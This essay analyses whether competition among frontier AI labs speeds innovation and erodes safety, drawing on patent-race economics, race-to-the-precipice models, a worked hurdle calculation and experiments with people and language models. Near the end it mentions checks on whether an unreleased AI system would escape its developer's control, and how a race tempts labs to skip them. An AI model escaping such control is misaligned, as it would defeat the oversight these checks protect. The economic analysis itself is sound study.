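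### What large firms can do

Joseph Schumpeter made the best-known case for large firms in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) summarises his argument that if competition immediately pushes the price of a new product down to its cost, the inventor can never recover the money spent on research. A firm with monopoly profits can also pay for research that a small competitor could not afford. Arrow accepted part of this. He pointed out that nobody can sensibly insure a research project against failure, because insurance would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed, but a large company that runs many small projects can spread the risk itself.

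Investors are willing to put more than $107bn into Anthropic in a single round of share sales, so lack of money is a weak argument against new competitors. The worry about returns is more serious. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) reports that economic models generally predict that competition encourages innovation when the inventor gets exclusive rights to the invention. Without exclusive rights, they generally predict the opposite, although there are important exceptions. AI labs rely mostly on secrecy, which does not stop a rival from discovering the same method independently. The theory is therefore less favourable to an AI race than Arrow's example suggests.

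### How a monopolist responds to a threat

*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) drops the assumption that only the monopolist can invent. Suppose the newcomer in the earlier example would have to share the market, earning $70m a year with the invention while the old monopolist earned $40m. The newcomer would pay up to $70m a year to get the invention first. The monopolist would pay up to $110m, the difference between the $150m it will earn if it wins and the $40m it will earn if it loses. It will lose its old profits whichever firm invents first, so the replacement effect disappears. The monopolist outbids the newcomer whenever the two firms would earn less in total as competitors than one would earn alone.

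Gilbert and Newbery assume that whoever spends the most is certain to get the invention. Reinganum's reply, *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (1984), found that the incumbent wins less than half the time when research is uncertain. An incumbent keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger does.

Evidence from British companies partly supports both arguments. Griffith, Van Reenen and Richard Blundell used a survey of more than 4,000 important innovations since the second world war. Industries that opened to imports or became less concentrated went on to innovate more. But within an industry, firms with larger market shares innovated more, and investors valued their innovations more highly. Large firms may therefore be good at innovating, provided they face competition.

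### The inverted U

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses one model to explain how competition can both encourage and discourage innovation. Each industry has two firms, which are either level in technology or one step apart. Level firms make some profit if they can avoid a price war. Tougher competition reduces that profit, so getting a step ahead becomes more valuable and both firms do more research. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect.

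A firm that is behind earns nothing and can at best draw level. Tougher competition reduces the profit from drawing level, so the laggard does less research, which is called the Schumpeterian effect. As competition increases, one of two level firms pulls ahead sooner and the laggard takes longer to catch up, so industries spend more time with one firm behind and with less incentive to do research.

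The paper's formulas give these results for an industry where the leader's profit is 20% of sales and a laggard that does no research copies the leader at an average rate of 0.2 steps a year.

| Profit of each firm when level | Research rate of each level firm | Research rate of a laggard | Time spent level | Total innovations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's profit (weak competition) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 43% | 0.496 |
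| A quarter of it | 0.38 | 0.18 | 33% | 0.511 |
| Nothing (fierce competition) | 0.46 | 0.15 | 27% | 0.504 |

As competition increases, innovation rises and then falls, which gives the inverted U. The curve is almost flat in this example. Fierce competition raises the research rate of level firms by 60%, but total innovation never changes by more than 3%, because laggards do less research and offset much of the increase. Easier copying moves the peak towards fiercer competition. If the copying rate is 0.3 instead of 0.2, innovation rises with competition throughout. AI methods leak quickly, so this part of the model is an argument for competition among the labs. But the model also assumes that a leader stops doing research, because if it advanced, its rival would automatically copy its previous technology, and the leading AI labs plainly don't stop.

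Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by average profit margins in 17 industries. Patenting peaked in industries with margins of about 5% of sales. On their fitted curve, an industry with margins of 10% had over a third fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no profit had over two-fifths fewer.

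Innovation can itself raise profit margins, which would distort such a comparison. The researchers therefore also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market. These reforms affected industries at different times and had little obvious connection with how innovative each industry was. The curve had the same shape in this analysis.

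Later studies have disagreed. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers, and suggested, to explain the difference, that British firms may have been closer to one another in technology. Griffith and Van Reenen mention a Spanish study that found a positive relationship, and an American one that found the same before 1982 but no relationship afterwards. Studies in France, Switzerland and the Netherlands support the inverted U. Griffith and Van Reenen, one of whom worked on the original paper, think that it has held up reasonably well and that competition helps innovation more often than it harms it.

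In *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, Gelman (2025) reanalysed the original data with different statistical methods. He put the probability that the curve rises and then falls at over 99%. But his model, like the original one, assumed that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also doubts that profit margins and patents are good measures of competition and innovation.

These doubts matter for AI. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so a measure based on operating profit would appear to place it beyond the most competitive end of the curve. Yet its high margin on serving customers looks more like a monopoly's. A curve that economists fitted to British industry 30 years ago can't show where frontier AI sits, but the mechanism behind it is more useful. More pressure would probably push labs that are nearly level to try harder, and it could persuade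 those further behind to give up.

### Races for a single discovery

Patent-race models are closer to what supporters of an AI race have in mind. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) found that discovery comes sooner when more firms compete. If one lab would take ten years on average, two equally good labs working independently would take five, and four would take two and a half.

But the gain from each extra lab shrinks quickly. Suppose each lab must build a $1bn data centre to take part, and the winner gets $10bn. If we ignore interest and running costs, labs have a reason to enter until there are ten, each with a one-in-ten chance of winning. The tenth data centre brings the discovery forward by only about six weeks. The tenth lab builds it anyway because it could win the whole prize, even though another lab would probably have won that prize a little later. Loury found that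 competition attracts too many firms when research has increasing returns at first, as it does when a lab can achieve little without expensive equipment.

Whether rivals make each lab work harder depends on how it pays for research. Loury assumed that a firm pays the whole cost at the start. An extra rival then makes the investment more likely to be wasted, so each firm spends less, although all of them together still make the discovery sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in their own *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that much of the spending continues until somebody wins. In their model a firm's expected profit is

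(hV − x)/(R + h + r) − F

where V is the value of the prize, x is the firm's yearly spending, h is the rate of discovery that this spending buys, R is the combined rate of its rivals, r is the interest rate and F is the cost of entry. A rival's success now ends the firm's spending as well as its hope of the prize. As R rises, each firm spends more.

Frontier labs have both kinds of costs. They pay salaries for as long as the work lasts, and their chip contracts commit them to paying whether or not they use the chips. More competition could therefore discourage a lab from signing a new contract while encouraging it to work harder with the chips it has already ordered.

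In both of these models, past research gives a firm no advantage. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) points out that such a contest is not a race, because nobody can pull ahead. At the other extreme, research is so predictable that a follower knows it will lose. Even a tiny lead can then make the follower give up, and the leader can go as slowly as a monopolist would. Harris and Vickers studied the cases in between in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try hardest when they are close together.

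The leading AI labs are closely matched, so these models predict that they will work hard. The models also predict that weaker competitors will leave, as Inflection and Adept did when Microsoft and Amazon hired away their founders. A larger reward for coming first does not help a lab that has no realistic chance of winning it.

### What happens when labs share a fixed supply of chips

The patent-race example assumed that each new lab brought its own equipment. If the supply of chips is fixed, an extra lab leaves less compute for the others. Suppose that n labs split a total C equally, and that each makes discoveries at a rate of (C/n)^a. The exponent a measures how strongly discovery depends on compute. The total rate is

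n × (C/n)^a = n^(1−a) × C^a

The table compares four labs with a single lab that has all the compute and a discovery rate of 1.

| Value of a | Rate of each of the four labs | Total rate of all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

If a is below 1, extra compute brings each lab diminishing returns, so dividing a fixed supply of chips among several labs raises the total rate of innovation. When a is 0.5, four labs together innovate twice as fast as one lab with all the chips. If a is above 1, dividing the chips lowers the total rate. With four labs and an a of about 1.2, it falls by about a quarter.

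Even a value of 0.5 doesn't guarantee faster progress. The labs' total rate of discovery matters most if the world needs only one discovery, from any lab. But a frontier model combines many discoveries, and each of the four labs makes them at only half the speed of the single lab. If they all keep their methods secret, the best available model will improve half as fast. To match the single lab, each would have to learn a third of what the other three discover, assuming no two labs discover the same thing. How much a race speeds up AI therefore depends partly on how much the labs' discoveries leak to one another.

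The right value of a for AI research depends on the type of work. Labs try out new methods in small experiments, and returns to these probably diminish, because researchers try their best ideas first and often need one result before they can plan the next test. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a value of 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles the pace of research, but this is an assumption rather than an estimate. For final training runs, the value of a could be above 1, because a lab with a quarter of the chips would have to train a smaller model or take much longer, and the benefits of some methods appear only at full scale.

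Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only a minority of its 2024 research compute for the final training runs of models it released. Most went to experiments and other research, which suggests that diminishing returns apply to much of what a lab does. Arrow gives another reason to have several labs. When nobody knows which approach will work, it is worth trying many and dropping the worst as researchers learn more. But he added that researchers should base each decision on everything known so far, which requires information to flow freely between projects. Competing labs try a variety of approaches, but much of what each one learns doesn't reach the others.

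A race can also attract new money. If four labs together have k times the single lab's compute, C, their total rate is 4^(1−a) × (kC)^a. When a is 1.2, 26% more compute cancels the loss from splitting it. The investment that followed ChatGPT far exceeded that, so the new capital may have mattered more than the number of competitors.

New investment takes time to produce new chips. In the short run, labs may bid against one another for the existing supply, which may be partly why GPU rental prices rose in early 2026. A race that started tomorrow would at first pull chips from other uses and raise chip owners' profits. The total supply could grow only as fast as manufacturers built factories and power companies connected data centres.

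### How Bell Labs' patents helped other inventors

Governments can also speed up innovation by letting more people use existing discoveries. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case with the American government. The settlement, a consent decree, required the company to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. The 7,820 patents came mostly from Bell Labs and made up about 1.3% of all American patents then in force.

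*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how often other companies' later patents cited the Bell patents with how often they cited similar patents that the decree did not cover. Citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% relative to the others over the first five years after the decree. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase.

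The researchers found no such increase in telecommunications equipment. AT&T still ran most of the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a newcomer with a better switchboard had few possible customers. Free access to an invention encouraged further work only where inventors could also sell the results.

This happened without anyone starting a race, but frontier AI differs from the Bell case. Patents are public, so other companies could already read about AT&T's inventions before the decree let them use those inventions for free. AI labs keep their methods secret, so a government would first have to make them reveal those methods. AT&T had also finished the research before it lost its royalties, whereas a lab would have less reason to pay for a discovery it expected to give away. Arrow saw this conflict as a general one, because society gets the most from information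 that is free to everyone.

### What happened in the Netflix Prize

A prize lets an organiser create a race and choose what the winner must achieve. In October 2006 Netflix offered $1m to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It gave entrants about 100m past ratings, and more than 5,000 teams submitted entries. Netflix also offered a yearly prize of $50,000 for the best progress so far, and made the winners publish their methods.

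In the first year the leading team improved on Netflix's software by 8.43%. Reaching 10% took almost two more years and a merger of several leading teams. In July 2009 two teams tied in the final test, and the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier received the whole $1m.

The contest attracted a great deal of research for very little money and spread the results widely, but it was less successful at improving Netflix. Two of the company's engineers, Amatriain and Basilico (2012), explained in *Netflix Recommendations* that it had adopted two methods from the first-year winners, but that the extra accuracy of the final entry did not justify the engineering work needed to use it. By then Netflix had also begun to stream films, which gave it better information about what people watched, so the contestants had kept working towards a target that had lost much of its value.

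Anyone with a decent computer could enter the Netflix Prize, but a frontier AI contest would require billions of dollars from each entrant. It would therefore attract far fewer teams, and the work they duplicated would cost much more.

### Did competition speed up AI?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. About a month earlier, Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4, which had led for a year. The timing is consistent with the theory that OpenAI eased off while it had no close rival and that all the labs sped up once they were level.

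Other things changed at about the same time. Labs learned to use reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems, and Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of these reasoning models. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew almost tenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. Either change could have sped up progress even if one company had made all the frontier models.

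These causes are hard to separate because competition may be part of the reason the labs bought so much compute. If it was, comparing periods with the same amount of compute but different amounts of competition would leave out one of the main ways competition could speed up innovation. The success of ChatGPT makes the causes even harder to separate, since it showed that people would pay for AI and so attracted both rivals and investment.

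OpenAI's record is mixed evidence on whether competition speeds up innovation. GPT-4's long lead is what one might expect from a company with little to fear from rivals. But after OpenAI regained the lead with one of the first reasoning models, it released a better one within months, before any rival had overtaken it. A company that wanted to protect its existing profits would have had little reason to release a better model so soon, unless it expected a rival to do so first.

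Competition probably caused some of the acceleration. It gave several companies a reason to buy huge amounts of compute, and it made them copy one another quickly, as when DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. The data cannot show how much of the acceleration would have happened anyway. They are even less useful for predicting what more competition would do now, because the labs that produced this acceleration were already close rivals.

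### Faster models and useful innovation

A higher score on Epoch AI's index means that a model can do more in tests, but it does not measure how much anyone benefits. Griffith and Van Reenen point out that productivity growth at most firms comes from adopting technology that others invented. A hospital may gain more from a cheap, reliable model that fits its record system than from a new frontier model that is slightly better at mathematics.

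Different kinds of competition encourage these two types of progress. Companies that sell access to the same open-weight model compete on price and service, which helps more people use it. A race with a large reward for reaching a capability first would push labs to try to set records, even if customers would rather have the existing model at half the price. The Netflix Prize had much the same problem in its last year and a half.

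There is still a good economic argument for more research. A company that makes a discovery captures only part of its value, and the rest goes to customers and to other firms that build on it. The company may also take business from its rivals, which benefits its owners but not society. Griffith and Van Reenen report that most studies find the benefits to other firms are larger than the losses to rivals, so companies do too little research overall. These studies cover ordinary industries and do not consider research that could cause a catastrophe.

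Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in basic research, whose results are useful mainly to other researchers. A company can profit from such work only if it stops others from using it, which slows everyone else down. A race would give the labs more reason to keep basic discoveries to themselves. Arrow thought governments and other organisations that do not depend on profit would have to pay for this research.

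## Why would a race lead developers to spend less on safety?

Patent-race models treat the invention as harmless, so a firm that hurries risks only its own money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions, but the AI they are building could cause a disaster. Economists have since built other models of this trade-off between speed and safety, and two researchers have tested a simple race on people recruited online.

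### How much safety a leader can afford

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

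A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can exist without dislike, because a large prize that goes only to the winner has the same effect.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by d. The follower can win only by taking fewer precautions:

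1. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must reduce its own safety below s − d.
2. If it does, its AI works with a probability of just under s − d, which is also its expected payoff.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking pays only if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), which means that s is greater than d/e.

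The leader can therefore choose safety of at most d/e, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with safety of almost 0.3, for an expected payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it lost.

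Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and treat this ceiling as the outcome, but the race could turn out worse. A follower that expects to lose gains nothing from its own precautions. If it took none, the leader would have to reduce its own safety to 0.2 to stay ahead.

Starting a race by offering a bigger reward for coming first raises e. If e rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same leader can maintain safety of only 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. A smaller lead has a similar effect. In Harris and Vickers's patent races, competitors work hardest when they are level, and in this model that is also when precautions most reduce their chances of winning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models have at times been almost level. Taken literally, the formula implies that such labs take almost no precautions. They do take some, so at least one of its assumptions is too pessimistic.

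### More rivals and better information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's ability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1 and enmity = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
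| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's ability is public, extra teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the leader's margin over the runner-up. That margin averages a third of a point with two teams and a sixth with five.

More surprisingly, knowing about teams' abilities increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival does the same to stay ahead. Teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own, have neither reason to cut precautions. In the table, the danger is greatest when teams know only their own ability, but at maximum enmity it can be greater when every team's ability is public.

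Extra teams can also make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. With µ at 5 and enmity still at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The result on information complicates the case for more disclosure by labs, because they can use leaderboards and reports on unreleased models to judge how close their rivals are. But the result concerns capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to agree on limits.

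### Why firms might race for a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

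A simpler example shows why this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources all firms put into speed, and the chance that the winner's AI works equals the fraction of its own resources it put into safety. A firm gets nothing if it loses or its AI fails. With n equal firms, each does best by putting a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources into speed. That is a third for each of two firms and 44% for each of five, whereas a firm with no rivals needs almost no speed. With more rivals, each firm starts with a smaller chance of winning, so it has more room to raise that chance.

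Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms still race to achieve AGI when the market is above a critical size, even though achieving it then has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

Suppose three evenly matched firms each value success at $100bn and a catastrophe at −$150bn, and the winner's AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning is then worth −$25bn on average. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so dropping out is worth −$75bn if it doesn't make the other firms more careful. Staying gives the firm a one-in-three chance of getting −$25bn instead of −$75bn, an improvement worth about $17bn. It will stay if taking part costs less than that, although all three firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

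This would explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support regulation because rules that apply to all of them relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement described much the same pressure. But a leading lab might also want rules that hinder its competitors, so its support does not prove that it feels pressure to sacrifice safety.

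Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer, because firms can spend more on both safety and speed, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting each lab's compute could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments to go slowly, or a cautious public developer can sometimes improve the outcome. Nobody has established whether today's industry is above or below the critical size.

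In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but further competitors make the players less reckless. If AI has an unknown limit of this kind, adding a lab to an industry that already has several could do less harm than the other models imply.

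### The price of one month's delay

The economist Li Gan puts illustrative numbers on these forces in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5%, even in a race, but racing leaves safety researchers less time to learn how to control the next AI model. In Gan's model, a year of their work reduces the later danger at any given level of capability by about 64%.

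A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, each lab keeps its own business, and one also wins a prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, and a year's head start over two level rivals raises that chance from 33% to 55%.

Suppose one of three labs is deciding whether to wait another month. Waiting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25% because the money arrives later and by 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Its delay makes only its own model safer, and that model accounts for a third of the industry's danger. The lab will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three labs would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%. An increase from 25% to 27% would be roughly enough.

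Gan calls this figure the lab's hurdle. The general formula is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month | Why it discourages delay |
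|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 | Later profits are worth less |
| Hazard externality | (N − 1)r | 0.5 | The lab ignores the protection its delay gives its two rivals |
| Contest | κ(N − 1)π | 7.5 | Delay gives rivals a better chance of the prize |

If a common rule made all three labs wait together, no lab would lose ground, and the industry would take into account all the danger to its members. Discounting would be the only remaining reason to hurry. The labs would then wait another month for a safety gain of 0.25%, about one thirty-third of what a racing lab would require.

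Even this rule leaves out most people who would be harmed, because the labs count only their own losses. It also leaves out the benefits of better AI to customers. The slow pace below would maximise the labs' joint profits, which may be very different from the best pace for society.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
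| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

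In the model, starting a race would correspond to making a head start matter more. Doubling the effect of a head start ends the takeoff period only about three months sooner, because the labs are already going fast, and raises the chance of catastrophe by six percentage points. Halving the effect would lower that chance by 26 points.

The contest matters most in this example, but its share of the improvement depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would achieve. If each lab first had to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the total improvement. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The contest and the uncounted danger reinforce each other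 because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the damage needs three times as much safety to make up for losing ground.

The effect of the number of labs is less certain than the table suggests. Each row holds the industry's total danger at a given pace constant, however many labs there are. If each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs don't necessarily race harder as their number grows. The overall chance of catastrophe still rises with each extra lab in Gan's calculations, which go up to five labs.

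### Publication, restraint and larger safety budgets

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone equally, so the lab would have to weigh all the extra danger against the benefit of arriving sooner.

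Labs are unlikely to publish this quickly or completely. A short delay would give the discoverer a head start, and private research would restore part of the race. Gan also doesn't account for published findings reaching foreign competitors.

A single lab can achieve much less than a common rule. If one of the three reduces its capability research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one from a common rule. If the lab makes a smaller cut, its rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the business they would keep anyway, and speed up when it is small. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about unilateral restraint, because in their model rivals should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too.

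Larger safety budgets help, but the labs use some of the extra safety to go faster. If every lab had to give 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

### How much depends on assumed numbers

None of these percentages is a forecast. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their compute to capability research and sets κ to produce that share, so this choice largely determines the size of the contest's contribution. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such fast development, given the other assumptions.

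Gan also works through a case in which racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. A common rule reduces that to 4%, so the gain is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The racing lab's hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. Averaged over the two orders of calculation, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, so the hazard externality matters slightly more.

If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ can make labs choose to spend half their compute on research. They would spend more than half even without a prize, because the danger is too small to outweigh even a small gain from arriving sooner. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5–10%, although the surveys do not assume a rapid takeoff. Someone who accepts a figure this low should put less weight on the contest, but could still expect labs to go faster than they would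 if they decided jointly.

### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in a simpler race. They recruited 471 people through the research website Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Many of the others failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or could not find a partner.

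Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each company chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points, which the two shared if they were tied.

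A winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the fraction of rounds in which it had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk and kept its points from the rounds.

In a race of average length, nine rounds, two companies that always played Safe would each make 59 points. If both always played Unsafe, each would expect 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Yet a company that played Unsafe just once against a rival that always played Safe would win the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk was 90%, that one choice would carry only a 10% risk and raise the company's expected total from 59 points to 99.

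Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and the difference between the 60% and 90% groups was almost zero. People in a 10% group, which the researchers added later, appear to have played Unsafe more often than the others, although one of the paper's captions gives the opposite result.

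Participants had more than twice the odds of playing Unsafe if their rival had just done so. People who played Unsafe in the first round tended to do so later. When both companies had just played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so people who were behind took more risks.

The evidence about falling behind is fragile. The effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices, and it did not hold for people who had just played Unsafe themselves. The effect of a rival's choice is stronger, but it shrank by more than half and narrowly missed significance in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Part of the apparent imitation may therefore come from differences between pairs.

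Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. It also left out the hazard externality, because a setback harmed only the company that had it. The results suggest that people in a race respond to each other as well as to the stated danger, but the behavior of players on a website is weak evidence of how companies with boards, safety staff and lawyers would act.

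### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow set of patterns.

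Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended most on the rival's last move, as people's did, whereas GPT-5-nano's depended most on its position in the race. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but when the researchers gave it a risk-loving character, it took more risks when it was ahead.

A model can choose a move without understanding the race. In a separate test, a small Qwen model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers did not run this full test on the seven models they compared with people. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect companies, or even other AI models, to behave the same way.

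### Where the models would fail

The three models assume that safety takes resources or time away from progress. A reader of the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Suppose that in the model by Armstrong and colleagues each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit. A leader 0.2 ahead, with enmity still at 0.5, can then raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If safety work speeds up development, it no longer conflicts with progress.

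The pressure to cut safety also depends on who a disaster would harm. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume it harms every firm equally. If it ruins only the company that caused it, and the loser of the race does as well as if the winner had succeeded, the follower has more reason to stay back, and the same leader can keep safety at 0.7. Developers therefore face less pressure to cut precautions when an accident would mostly harm the company responsible, as when a faulty product leads to lawsuits, than when it would be a catastrophe nobody could escape.

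Delay must also make AI safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two countries racing to AGI, assumes that the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research and is almost zero if a country deploys immediately. In Gan's model, extra time helps only because safety researchers keep learning. If they learned nothing, going slowly would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a rule shared by all the labs would not slow them. Researchers may need more capable models to solve some safety problems, in which case an early pause would achieve less than a later one.

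A race also requires a reward for coming first. If the first lab's advantage disappears within weeks, as leads on capability rankings often do, a month's head start may be worth much less than Gan assumes, unless managers believe that the next lead will be permanent. The three models leave out customers who pay more for safer products, and the possibility that firms restrain one another by threatening to speed up if a rival does.

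The race models therefore fit best where safety work doesn't help win customers. For example, spending an extra month checking whether an unreleased AI system would escape its developer's control delays the lab and protects its rivals as much as itself, so a race gives the lab a strong reason to skip the check.

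## When does competition make products safer?

Models of racing mostly leave out customers who want a safe product. The car industry shows how much such customers can influence manufacturers. In 1997 Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, began to publish star ratings for new cars. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but within months Volvo's S40 did. The Rover 100 got one star and its sales collapsed. Rover stopped making it before the end of the year, although it was still legal to sell.

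Euro NCAP also rated how well each car protected pedestrians, and carmakers were slower to improve that score. The Renault Laguna earned the first top mark for protecting occupants in 2001, but no car earned the top mark for protecting pedestrians until the Citroën C6 in 2005. Protecting pedestrians may have been the harder engineering problem, but car buyers also have less reason to pay for strangers' safety than for their own.

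### How rivalry could make AI safer

A business that uses AI to write software loses money when the model makes mistakes, and it can switch to another lab. Even critics of relying on competition accept that this pressure works. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a chief executive promising on a Sunday to fix a misbehaving model, with some fixes due that day. It adds that once one lab solves such a problem, customers will expect its rivals to solve it too.

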